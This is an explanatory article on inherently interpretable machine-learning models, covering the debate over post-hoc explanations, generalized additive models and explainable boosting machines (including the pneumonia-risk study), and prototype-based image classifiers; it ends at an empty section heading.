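# Glass-box models built to match black boxes: explainable boosting machines, neural additive models and prototype networks

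## Two responses to black-box models

A glass-box model, also called an inherently interpretable model, is a machine-learning model that a person can read, so its own calculation, or a stated part of it, serves as the explanation of its predictions. A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs anyone can inspect but whose calculation nobody can follow in practice. Banks, hospitals and courts use both kinds to estimate risks, and researchers disagree about what to do when a model predicts well but nobody can read it. One camp keeps the black box and uses a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation of its behaviour. The other camp builds glass-box models and holds that they often lose little or no accuracy.

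### How a model becomes a black box

A single decision tree is easy to follow because it is a series of yes-or-no questions (did the loan applicant miss more than one payment last year?) that leads to a prediction. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Each tree is still readable, but the ensemble's prediction depends on all of them, and there may be thousands.

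A deep neural network has the same problem, though its structure is different. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before it and passes them through a simple non-linear function. After several layers, no single weight has a meaning on its own because its effect depends on the others, so an engineer who can read every weight may still be unable to say why the network rejected a loan application.

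Secrecy can also make a model opaque. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that a company keeps proprietary. Her proprietary example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner published it. Publishing a forest of a thousand decision trees would not make it understandable. The methods described here all address complexity rather than secrecy.

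### One loan refusal, two explanations

Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default for an applicant with two late payments in the past year, debts equal to 45% of income and a three-year credit history. Many models first compute a score that rises with the predicted risk, then convert it into a probability. The score is usually the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, which equals ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. This applicant's logit is 1.1, or about 75%, and the lender refuses the loan. The table gives two explanations of the score, with invented figures, one from a glass-box model and one for a black box that produces the same score.

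| | Glass-box model | Black box, explained post hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Two late payments | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Debts at 45% of income | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Three-year credit history | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Score (logit) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The glass-box model here is a generalized additive model (GAM), whose score is a constant plus one function of each input feature. It made its prediction by looking up one value on each of three curves and adding them to the constant, so the column of figures is the calculation itself. Every applicant with two late payments receives the same +1.2, and the lender can print the whole curve for late payments and check it before any loan applications arrive.

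The figures for the black box come from a second procedure, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat any explanation of a prediction as a small model of the larger one, and SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. Each feature's share is a weighted average of the changes in output when that feature is added to the possible groups of other features. The starting value and the shares always sum to the black box's output. The shares also depend on a value function, a rule for what the black box would output if it had only some of the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof of SHAP's uniqueness leaves the choice of value function open, so two analysts can attach different shares to the same refusal. Another applicant with two late payments may also get a figure quite unlike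 +0.9, since the black box can treat late payments differently depending on the rest of the file.

LIME, another widely used post-hoc method, generates many altered copies of a case, runs the black box on each and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black box, π measures closeness to the case, L measures how badly g reproduces f near the case, and Ω penalises the complexity of g. For the loan, g might be a weighted sum of three features, valid only for applicants much like this one.

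A glass-box model can also be explained with short rules. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a readable credit model and an algorithm that finds rules consistent with it. For one applicant whom the model rated high risk, the algorithm returned a rule that 700 earlier cases also satisfied, and the model had rated all of them high risk.

### Transparency and faithfulness

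Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave the two approaches the names most later writers use: transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. He distinguished three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third level, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure, for instance when one can prove that it will converge to a unique solution.

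A GAM with five curves is both simulatable and decomposable, while one with five hundred is at best decomposable. Lipton therefore argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough model of any of these types can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He adds that readable parts can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

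Both camps claim that their explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A judge who reads a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction may be worse off than a judge who reads none. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation.

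Researchers test for faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests to three assumptions. The first is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be wrong. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. This assumption underlies the erasure test, in which researchers remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. The tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all three assumptions, but they insist that "inherently interpretable" models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods.

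### Rudin's argument for high-stakes decisions

Rudin's 2019 paper is the best-known statement of the glass-box position. It concerns decisions with serious consequences, such as those about bail, medical treatment and credit.

The first is that a post-hoc explanation must, as a matter of logic, be wrong somewhere unless it agrees with the black box in every respect. If it did, it would be the same model in readable form, and the lender could discard the black box. Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations would then be wrong, and a refused applicant could not know whether hers was one of them.

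Even an explanation model that matches all of a black box's predictions can misdescribe how the black box computes them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data that Rudin discusses, so an explanation model that used race could reproduce the predictions of a black box that never received race as an input. Explanations can also be incomplete. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced an image classifier but doesn't show how the classifier used them, so the maps of the same image for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" may look almost identical.

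The two sides nearly agree on the logical point. Ribeiro and colleagues grant that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, which is why LIME aims only to match the model closely near one case. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that every simplification loses something, but they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is and decide whether that is enough for the purpose. Rudin's 90% is an illustration, and the real rate of misleading explanations in any given lending system has to be measured.

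The second part of Rudin's argument is empirical. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, especially for structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like income or number of arrests. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading its models, finding faults in the data and trying again.

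In 2018 FICO, the US credit-scoring company, ran a public competition in which entrants were to build a black box and then explain it. Chen, Lin and colleagues submitted a readable additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), they reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. Comparisons of this kind often use the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

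Rudin also offers a hypothesis for why we should expect such results elsewhere. Finite data usually allow many different models that predict about equally well, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably includes a readable model. Much of her evidence comes from projects she took part in, including the FICO entry, and none of it shows that a readable model exists for every task. Her proposed policy would therefore bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

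### The case for keeping the black box

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue instead that requiring a model to be readable makes it less flexible, accurate and useful for the tasks people want machine learning to do. In their example, judging the sentiment of a sentence, the vocabulary is too large for a short list of rules. An additive model that scores words one at a time also has trouble with "This is not bad", because the meaning depends on the combination of words. Images and sound pose the same difficulty, since a single pixel means nothing alone.

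They also argue that a post-hoc method that works on any model lets a firm replace its model without retraining staff to read a new kind of explanation, and lets it compare an old system with a new one on equal terms. The same black box can yield a short explanation for a customer and a long one for an auditor. Imperfect explanations can still expose a bad model. For example, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy would have looked good on that figure alone, but when Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to it, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers.

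Most organisations also already have black boxes. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Among the organisations that used explanations, feature-importance scores were the most common kind, usually Shapley values. One lender gave loan officers such scores for a model of repayment. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that firms in insurance and lending usually lack the specialists to design their own glass-box model, so they take a general-purpose network off the shelf and think about explanation later. Most of the explanations that Bhatt and colleagues found went to engineers checking their own models, and few reached the people affected by the decisions.

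Another objection to transparent models is that they may be less accurate. Lipton warns that a transparent model that wins doctors' trust now may hold back better care later. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a stronger version of the argument, that doctors have a duty to use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This objection holds only where the black box is more accurate, which Rudin disputes.

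The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that interpretable models built on a few carefully chosen features are sometimes as accurate as black boxes, and that law or ethics may require exact explanations. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing, expertise and analyst time, but considers the extra resources worthwhile when the stakes are high. Her strongest examples use tabular data, while theirs use text and images. They disagree directly about images, where Rudin maintains that a network's own computation can serve as its explanation with little loss of accuracy.

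### Three families between the camps

Explainable boosting machines, neural additive models and prototype networks are each designed to satisfy both camps, and proponents claim that they partly reconcile the two. This is true only if the models come close to the accuracy of black boxes on the same data and their built-in explanations are faithful.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM, usually with some added functions of two features together. Its training procedure builds the curves from small boosted trees, one feature at a time. Some of the most accurate black boxes for tabular data are also built from boosted trees, so comparing them with an EBM directly tests how much accuracy the additive constraint loses. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in a free software package and described it as able to match many black-box models.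 The release also gave firms without specialists a ready-made glass-box model. Neural additive models keep the additive form but replace the trees with small neural networks, one for each feature.

Prototype networks classify images. They begin with a convolutional network, called the backbone, which slides small filters across a picture to detect local patterns such as edges and combines these, layer by layer, into larger ones. The backbone turns the picture into feature vectors in a latent space, where the network can measure how similar two inputs are. A prototype network stores certain latent vectors tied to training images, or to parts of them, and classifies a new picture by its closeness to them. Lipton had listed a similar method as post-hoc, in which an ordinary network is trained first and the user is then shown the training examples nearest to a new case in its latent space. Prototype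 networks make the comparison a step in the prediction, which is why Rudin counts their explanations as the model's actual computation.

The backbone of a prototype network, however, remains an ordinary black box. Madsen and colleagues object that many supposedly interpretable networks constrain only part of the model, an objection that also applies to other built-in designs such as attention and concept bottlenecks. Unlike an additive model, which shows everything that goes into its score, a prototype network shows a comparison between vectors. Whether two image patches with similar vectors are alike in any way that a person would recognise depends on the unreadable backbone.

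## From spline-based additive models to the explainable boosting machine, 1986–2019

The explainable boosting machine combines a type of model from 1980s statistics with a training method from machine learning. The model is the GAM, and its formula is

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fK(xK)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a case with features x1 to xK, and b is a constant. Each f is the curve for one feature, called its shape function. The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the terms are added. When y is a quantity such as a house price, g usually leaves E[y] unchanged. When y is a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability and g is the logit, as in the loan example. If every shape function is a straight line, the formula becomes ordinary linear or logistic regression.

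### Smooth curves, fitted one at a time

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced these models because a feature's effect often doesn't follow a straight line. One alternative was to fit a smooth surface over all the features at once, estimating each point from similar cases. But with many features, hardly any two cases are similar in every respect, so the estimate has to draw on dissimilar ones. A curve for a single feature only needs cases that are similar in that feature, and there are usually plenty of those.

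Hastie and Tibshirani drew each curve with a running-lines smoother. For each value of the feature, it fits a straight line to the nearest data points on either side and records the line's height at that value. A narrow window of points produces a curve that follows the noise, and a very wide one produces a straight line. They chose the width by cross-validation, predicting each point from a curve fitted without it and keeping the width that gave the smallest errors.

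To fit several curves together, they used backfitting, which subtracts the constant and all the other current curves from y, smooths what is left against one feature, and uses the result as that feature's new curve. It does this for each feature in turn and keeps cycling until the error stops falling. For yes-or-no outcomes, they placed backfitting inside an outer loop. If η is the current logit for a case and p is the matching probability, the outer loop replaces the outcome y (0 or 1) with η + (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), gives the case a weight of p(1 − p), runs backfitting on the new targets, and repeats.

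One of their examples used data on 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model estimated the chance of surviving five years from the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of cancerous lymph nodes in the armpit. Replacing straight lines with curves reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.75 to 308.22 and added about four parameters. In another example, with 157 records of heart transplants, the curve for age was flat up to about 45 and then rose steeply. A quadratic formula fitted to the same data could not stay flat and then rise, so it showed the risk falling first. There were too few records to decide between the two curves.

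Hastie and Tibshirani expected other smoothers to work as well or better, and splines later became the usual choice. A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. Software for fitting spline-based GAMs minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ ∫ [fi''(xi)]² dxi. The second derivative fi'' measures how sharply the curve fi bends, so a larger λ makes the curves straighter and less able to follow the data closely.

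### Small trees instead of splines, 2012

Smooth curves can't show sudden jumps, but Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) point out in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* that many real relationships have them. Water freezes at a particular temperature, and lenders, universities and doctors often apply fixed cut-offs. Caruana later argued in his lecture slides, *Explanation & Interpretability*, that statisticians had fitted GAMs too conservatively, which made the models both less accurate and less intelligible.

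Lou and colleagues replaced the splines with small decision trees. A tree that uses one feature divides that feature's range into intervals and assigns each a constant value, so its graph looks like a staircase. They combined many trees by gradient boosting, which trains each new tree on the residuals, the differences between the actual outcomes and the current predictions. Ordinary boosting lets a tree use any mixture of features, but their version takes the features in turn and gives each tree only one, so the sum of the trees is still a GAM. At each step they also used bagging, fitting trees to many random resamples of the data and averaging them so that the result depends less on a few unusual cases.

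They tested splines and trees, each with several fitting methods, on twelve datasets, one of them synthetic. The table shows three of the datasets and the overall average, and lower figures are better. The figures for concrete strength, a regression problem, are root mean squared errors. The other two datasets are classification problems, and their figures are the percentages of cases misclassified.

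| | Linear or logistic regression | GAM with splines | GAM with boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 10.43 | 5.67 | 4.89 | 4.98 |
| Spam e-mail | 7.67% | 6.43% | 4.78% | 4.48% |
| Letters, first or second half of the alphabet | 27.54% | 17.47% | 17.21% | 6.23% |
| Average of the 11 real datasets, splines = 1 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Most of the gain came from allowing curves. Switching from splines to trees reduced the error by about another 5% on average, but the trees had to be very small. On a dataset about computer activity, bagged trees with two leaves (end points) had an error of 2.59, compared with 2.81 for splines and 4.16 for trees with sixteen leaves. To find out why, Lou and colleagues trained each model on ten random samples of the same data. The splines gave nearly the same predictions each time but sometimes missed real structure.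 The predictions of the large trees changed too much from sample to sample. Splines still did better on a few problems, including one about music.

### Pairs of features, 2013

The letters problem shows the limit of the additive form, since neither kind of GAM came near the random forest. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and a sum of separate curves cannot represent this. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added functions of two features:

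g(E[y]) = b + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

A generalized additive model with pairwise terms is called a GA2M. People can still read a pairwise term because it can be drawn as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the amount added to the score. Choosing the pairs is difficult because a dataset with 46 features has 1,035 of them, and fitting a full model to each would take too long.

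The FAST algorithm ranks pairs of features with a very crude model. It starts from the residuals of the finished single-feature model, so any remaining pattern must come from interactions or noise. For each pair, it cuts each feature once, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the lowest sum of squared errors. It then ranks the pairs from lowest error to highest. FAST stores running totals of the residuals and the number of cases below each possible cut, so it can score a new combination with a few additions instead of rereading the data.

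On 10,000 synthetic cases with eleven known interactions, FAST ranked ten of them above all other pairs. It took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the single-feature model, while the most accurate rival method took almost a week. But FAST needs a lot of data when there are many features. With 100 features (4,950 pairs), its rankings were poor until the dataset had about a million cases. It can also select a false pair when two features are closely correlated, although in a test of this, the false pair's contribution shrank quickly once boosting began.

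On the letters problem, adding pairwise terms cut the error from 17.84% to 8.62%, compared with 6.16% for a random forest. Across ten datasets, the GA2M was nearly as accurate as the forest on average and more accurate on three. These results do not show that a readable model can match a forest, because on the five datasets with the most features, Lou and colleagues included 1,000 pairs, which is too many heat maps for anyone to study.

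### Training an EBM step by step

The EBM is a fast implementation of the GA2M, with some changes to the training. Before training, the software sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins. The 2013 GA2M used 256 bins per feature, each holding about the same number of cases. Binning rarely made the model less accurate, and it saved time and memory because the computer had to consider only 255 cuts per feature and could store each value in one byte.

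Training begins with the same constant prediction for every case. The software fits a small tree to the residuals using only the first feature, multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate, and adds the result to that feature's shape function. It then updates the residuals and repeats these steps for each remaining feature before returning to the first. Nori and colleagues recommended a learning rate of 0.01 and 5,000 of these rounds for the best results, though the package's default settings in 2019 were chosen for speed.

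The learning rate matters most when features overlap. Suppose two columns of a table are identical, so either could explain the same effect. If each tree counts in full, the first column gets the whole effect. With a learning rate of r, the first column gets a share of 1 / (2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5 and just over half when r is 0.01. At a very low rate, the order of the features therefore hardly matters. An even split is still only a convention, which is one reason the graphs need careful reading when features are correlated.

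The software uses bagging at two levels. Inner bags are resamples within a single boosting step, as in the 2012 method. Outer bags are resamples used to retrain the whole model. The software averages the retrained models and uses the spread between them to calculate error bars for each graph. The recommended settings used 100 inner bags and 100 outer bags.

Once the single-feature curves are finished, the software freezes them, ranks the feature pairs with FAST and boosts the chosen pairs in the same round-robin way. The user decides how many pairs to include. The default was ten in 2023, according to Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble's *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*.

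By this point the model may contain thousands of trees for each feature, but each of those trees uses that feature alone, so it gives the same output for all cases in the same bin. The software can therefore add up the trees once and store one number for each bin. This makes each shape function a lookup table and each pairwise term a grid. Prediction then needs only lookups, additions and the inverse link function, as InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page describes. A random forest cannot be reduced to small tables like these, because its trees mix features and a table for it would need a cell for every combination of values.

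### A worked example with four rows

The method is easy to follow by hand on a dataset with two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The four rows (x1, x2, y) are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 3), (1, 0, 5) and (1, 1, 9). The learning rate is 0.5, and the loss is squared error, so the best prediction for a group of rows is the average of their target values.

The model starts by predicting the average of y, 4.5, for every row, which leaves residuals of −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5. The first tree uses only x1. The average residual is −2.5 where x1 is 0 and +2.5 where x1 is 1. The model multiplies these averages by 0.5 and adds the results, −1.25 and +1.25, to its predictions, which become 3.25, 3.25, 5.75 and 5.75.

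The second tree completes the first pass. It uses only x2 and the new residuals, which are −2.25, −0.25, −0.75 and 3.25. They average −1.5 where x2 is 0 and +1.5 where x2 is 1, so the tree adds −0.75 or +0.75.

| x1 | x2 | y | Prediction after first pass | Prediction in the limit | Error in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
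| 1 | 1 | 9 | 6.5 | 8.5 | +0.5 |

Each further pass halves the remaining gap. The contribution of x1 grows in size from 1.25 to 1.875 to 2.1875. In the limit, x1 adds −2.5 or +2.5 and x2 adds −1.5 or +1.5. The entire model consists of these four numbers and the constant 4.5, regardless of the number of trees used to fit it.

The errors of 0.5 never disappear, because no sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2 can fit these rows exactly. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises y by 2 when x1 is 0 and by 4 when x1 is 1, but the additive model predicts an increase of 3 in both cases. FAST would detect this interaction because one cut on each feature puts every row in its own quadrant, which reduces the sum of squared errors from 1 to 0. The pairwise term is a grid of four cells that adds 0.5 where x1 and x2 are equal and subtracts 0.5 where they differ, so the model fits all four rows exactly.

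### The pneumonia study

The best-known application of these models is a study of pneumonia deaths, published by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The study grew out of a US research project in the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

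The researchers nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients, because one of the other methods had produced a readable rule that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

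The networks had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature or without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they did not know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might have rated them as low-risk without anyone noticing. The team chose logistic regression, which had the same fault with asthma but let them see it and change the weight.

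Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and has 46 features for each patient, including age, medical history, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. Caruana's team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, using the same split as the earlier project.

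| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC on pneumonia, although the best and worst models differed by less than 0.02. Some of its lead over logistic regression came from how it handled continuous features. Doctors had divided these features into ranges by hand for the regression, with ten ranges for age. When the researchers gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The table doesn't include a neural network, the most accurate type of model in the original project.

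The GA2M had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and one for each of ten pairs of features, few enough for a doctor to review them all. The age term is flat at −0.27 up to age 50 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds 1.0 or more to the logit. The baseline logit is −2.197, a 10% risk. If a patient is 86, has a fever that adds exactly 1.0, and has zero for every other term, the total is −2.197 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.847, and the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^0.847), or 30%.

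The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or unmeasured. A heat map showed an interaction between age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer the youngest had the highest risk, probably because they had developed the disease in childhood and doctors could not cure it.

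### Editing a shape function

The GA2M also gave asthma a negative score, but this time the problem was visible in one of the 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues say it could be repaired by deleting the term, so that asthma has no effect on the score, or by having a medical expert redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. They found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which may also have led to earlier or more intensive treatment, and recommended investigating both before deciding whether to edit those terms.

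Such edits are possible because each term is centred, meaning that it averages zero over the training patients. Deleting one therefore doesn't change the average score, and the other graphs stay the same. Retraining the model without the asthma feature, by contrast, could let features correlated with asthma take over part of its effect.

Editing a graph depends on the expert's judgement, because the records contain little evidence about how far to raise the curve for asthmatics with pneumonia who stay at home. Test accuracy is not a reliable check on the edit either. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so a corrected model could easily score worse on them than the original. Caruana and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for a repaired model. Caruana (2017) saw the problem with the test data as a reason not to rely on test accuracy alone. In a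 lecture, he imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and argued that it would still be unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

The study is strong evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern that test accuracy does not reveal. It is weaker evidence against post-hoc explanation, which the researchers did not try. A method such as SHAP might also have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But the researchers could correct the GA2M by changing one number, whereas with a black box they would have had to retrain the model or alter its data, and check that the correction had worked for every kind of patient.

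Later versions of the InterpretML package added built-in support for simple edits to a model. Greenwell and colleagues describe a function that multiplies a chosen term by any constant, so a factor of zero removes the term's effect and a factor of 0.5 halves it.

### When the model has thousands of terms

The second column of the table above comes from a much larger problem in the same paper, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered 195,901 patients and 3,956 features, and the model had more than 4,000 terms. The GA2M practically tied with boosted trees, but nobody could review all its graphs. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's score.

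For one patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays, counted over different periods. The next two came from large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. These six terms are a useful summary, but they add only about 1.5 to the logit, and a risk of 93% is an increase of nearly 5 over the baseline on that scale. Most of that increase comes from the model's other terms.

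EBMs are prone to this kind of growth because the round-robin training gives every feature a term, useful or not. Greenwell and colleagues trained one on 369 features of patients with ALS, a disease of the nervous system, to predict how fast it would progress, and the model had 379 terms. They then reweighted the terms with the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. This left 19 terms and hardly changed the error. They measured that error on the same patients they had used to choose the strength of the penalty, so their estimate may be slightly too low.

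### The InterpretML release, 2019

When Nori and colleagues released the InterpretML package, they compared the EBM's AUC with those of four other models on five public datasets. The other models included XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for boosted trees.

| Dataset (number of cases) | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
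| Breast cancer (569) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom customers leaving (7,043) | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Adult income (32,561) | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit-card fraud (284,807) | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.685 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

The EBM had the best or joint-best score on four of the five datasets, which was the evidence for the claim that it could match many black boxes. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that its main drawback was slower training, but noted that it was among the fastest models at making predictions.

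The 2019 comparison was modest. All the models ran with their default settings, whereas anyone using boosted trees in earnest would have tuned them first. LightGBM scored 0.685 on credit-card fraud, far below even logistic regression, which suggests that its defaults suited that dataset badly. The EBM had its clearest win on heart disease, but that dataset had only 303 cases, so chance could have affected the result. On breast cancer and fraud, logistic regression did as well as the EBM or slightly better, so those two datasets could not show whether the EBM's more flexible curves were useful. Later benchmarks have used more datasets and newer competitors.

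## Image classifiers that compare parts with stored examples, 2018–2019

People can read a shape function because its feature means the same thing in every case, but a position in a photograph has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 50, column 80 may belong to a beak in one picture and to the sky in the next, so a curve for that pixel would mix the effects of everything that appeared there. Moving the camera slightly would also change the input to every curve.

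A GAM would also need an unmanageable number of curves. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, three per pixel, and each would need its own curve. Pairwise terms would not help much, because there are about 11.3 billion possible pairs and two pixels are hardly more informative than one. *Neural Additive Image Model* (2024) attributes the limited interpretability of additive models on images to image features being complex and highly nonlinear. Rudin argues that sparsity, which keeps a model readable by limiting it to a few inputs, makes no sense for pixels, and that experts who explain how they classified a picture usually point to parts of it.

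*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) gives a general recipe for replacing pixels with larger units. The model's score is Σ θi(x) hi(x), where each hi(x) measures how far an understandable concept is present in the image x, and θi(x) is that concept's weight for that image. The concepts could be groups of pixels, filters that experts have designed by hand, or, as in prototype networks, closeness to stored examples. Researchers still use groups of pixels. For example, *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) describes a classifier that hides whole regions of a picture instead of scattered pixels, because people perceive objects through their parts.

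### Whole images as prototypes

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) describes a network that classifies a picture by its distance from a small set of prototypes. Its latent space comes from an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture into a short vector and whose decoder turns such a vector back into a picture. On MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network stored 15 prototypes in the same 40-number form, so the decoder could draw each one as a digit.

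To classify a new digit, the network computes the squared distance between the digit's vector and each prototype, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. It then takes a weighted sum of the 15 distances for each of the ten classes, and the softmax function converts these sums into probabilities. A large distance means a poor match, so the weights that matter most are negative. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class 0, which gives an image far from that prototype a very low score for 0.

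Training minimises a cost with four terms:

L = E + λR + λ1R1 + λ2R2

E is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the training images, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. R is the average squared difference between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. R1 is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image, and R2 is the average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype. When Li and colleagues left out R1 on a set of computer-drawn cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without R2, some of the prototypes looked much like each other, and the set of prototypes covered the data poorly.

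The network classified 99.22% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size. On the car images, where the task was to identify the viewing angle, it classified 93.5% of the 154 test images correctly. A version without the interpretable parts scored 94.2%, a difference of one image. The decoded car prototypes were all the same average colour, which showed that the network had learned not to use colour when judging the angle.

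A decoded picture, seen without the weights, could mislead a reader about what its prototype did. One MNIST prototype looked like a 2, but its most negative weights were for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14), and its weight for 2 was only −2.69. Li and colleagues pointed out that the picture resembles a 7 if one covers its tail and an 8 if one joins its ends.

The design failed on natural photographs because the decoder could not produce realistic prototypes for them. The earlier test images were simpler, which may explain the difference. MNIST digits are centred on an empty background, and even on small greyscale pictures of clothing the decoded prototypes lost details such as stripes and collars. Bird species often differ only in equally small details, and the background and the bird's pose vary between photographs. A whole-image prototype also has to match everything in the picture at once, so the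 network cannot compare a bird's head with one stored example and its wing with another.

### The bird photographs

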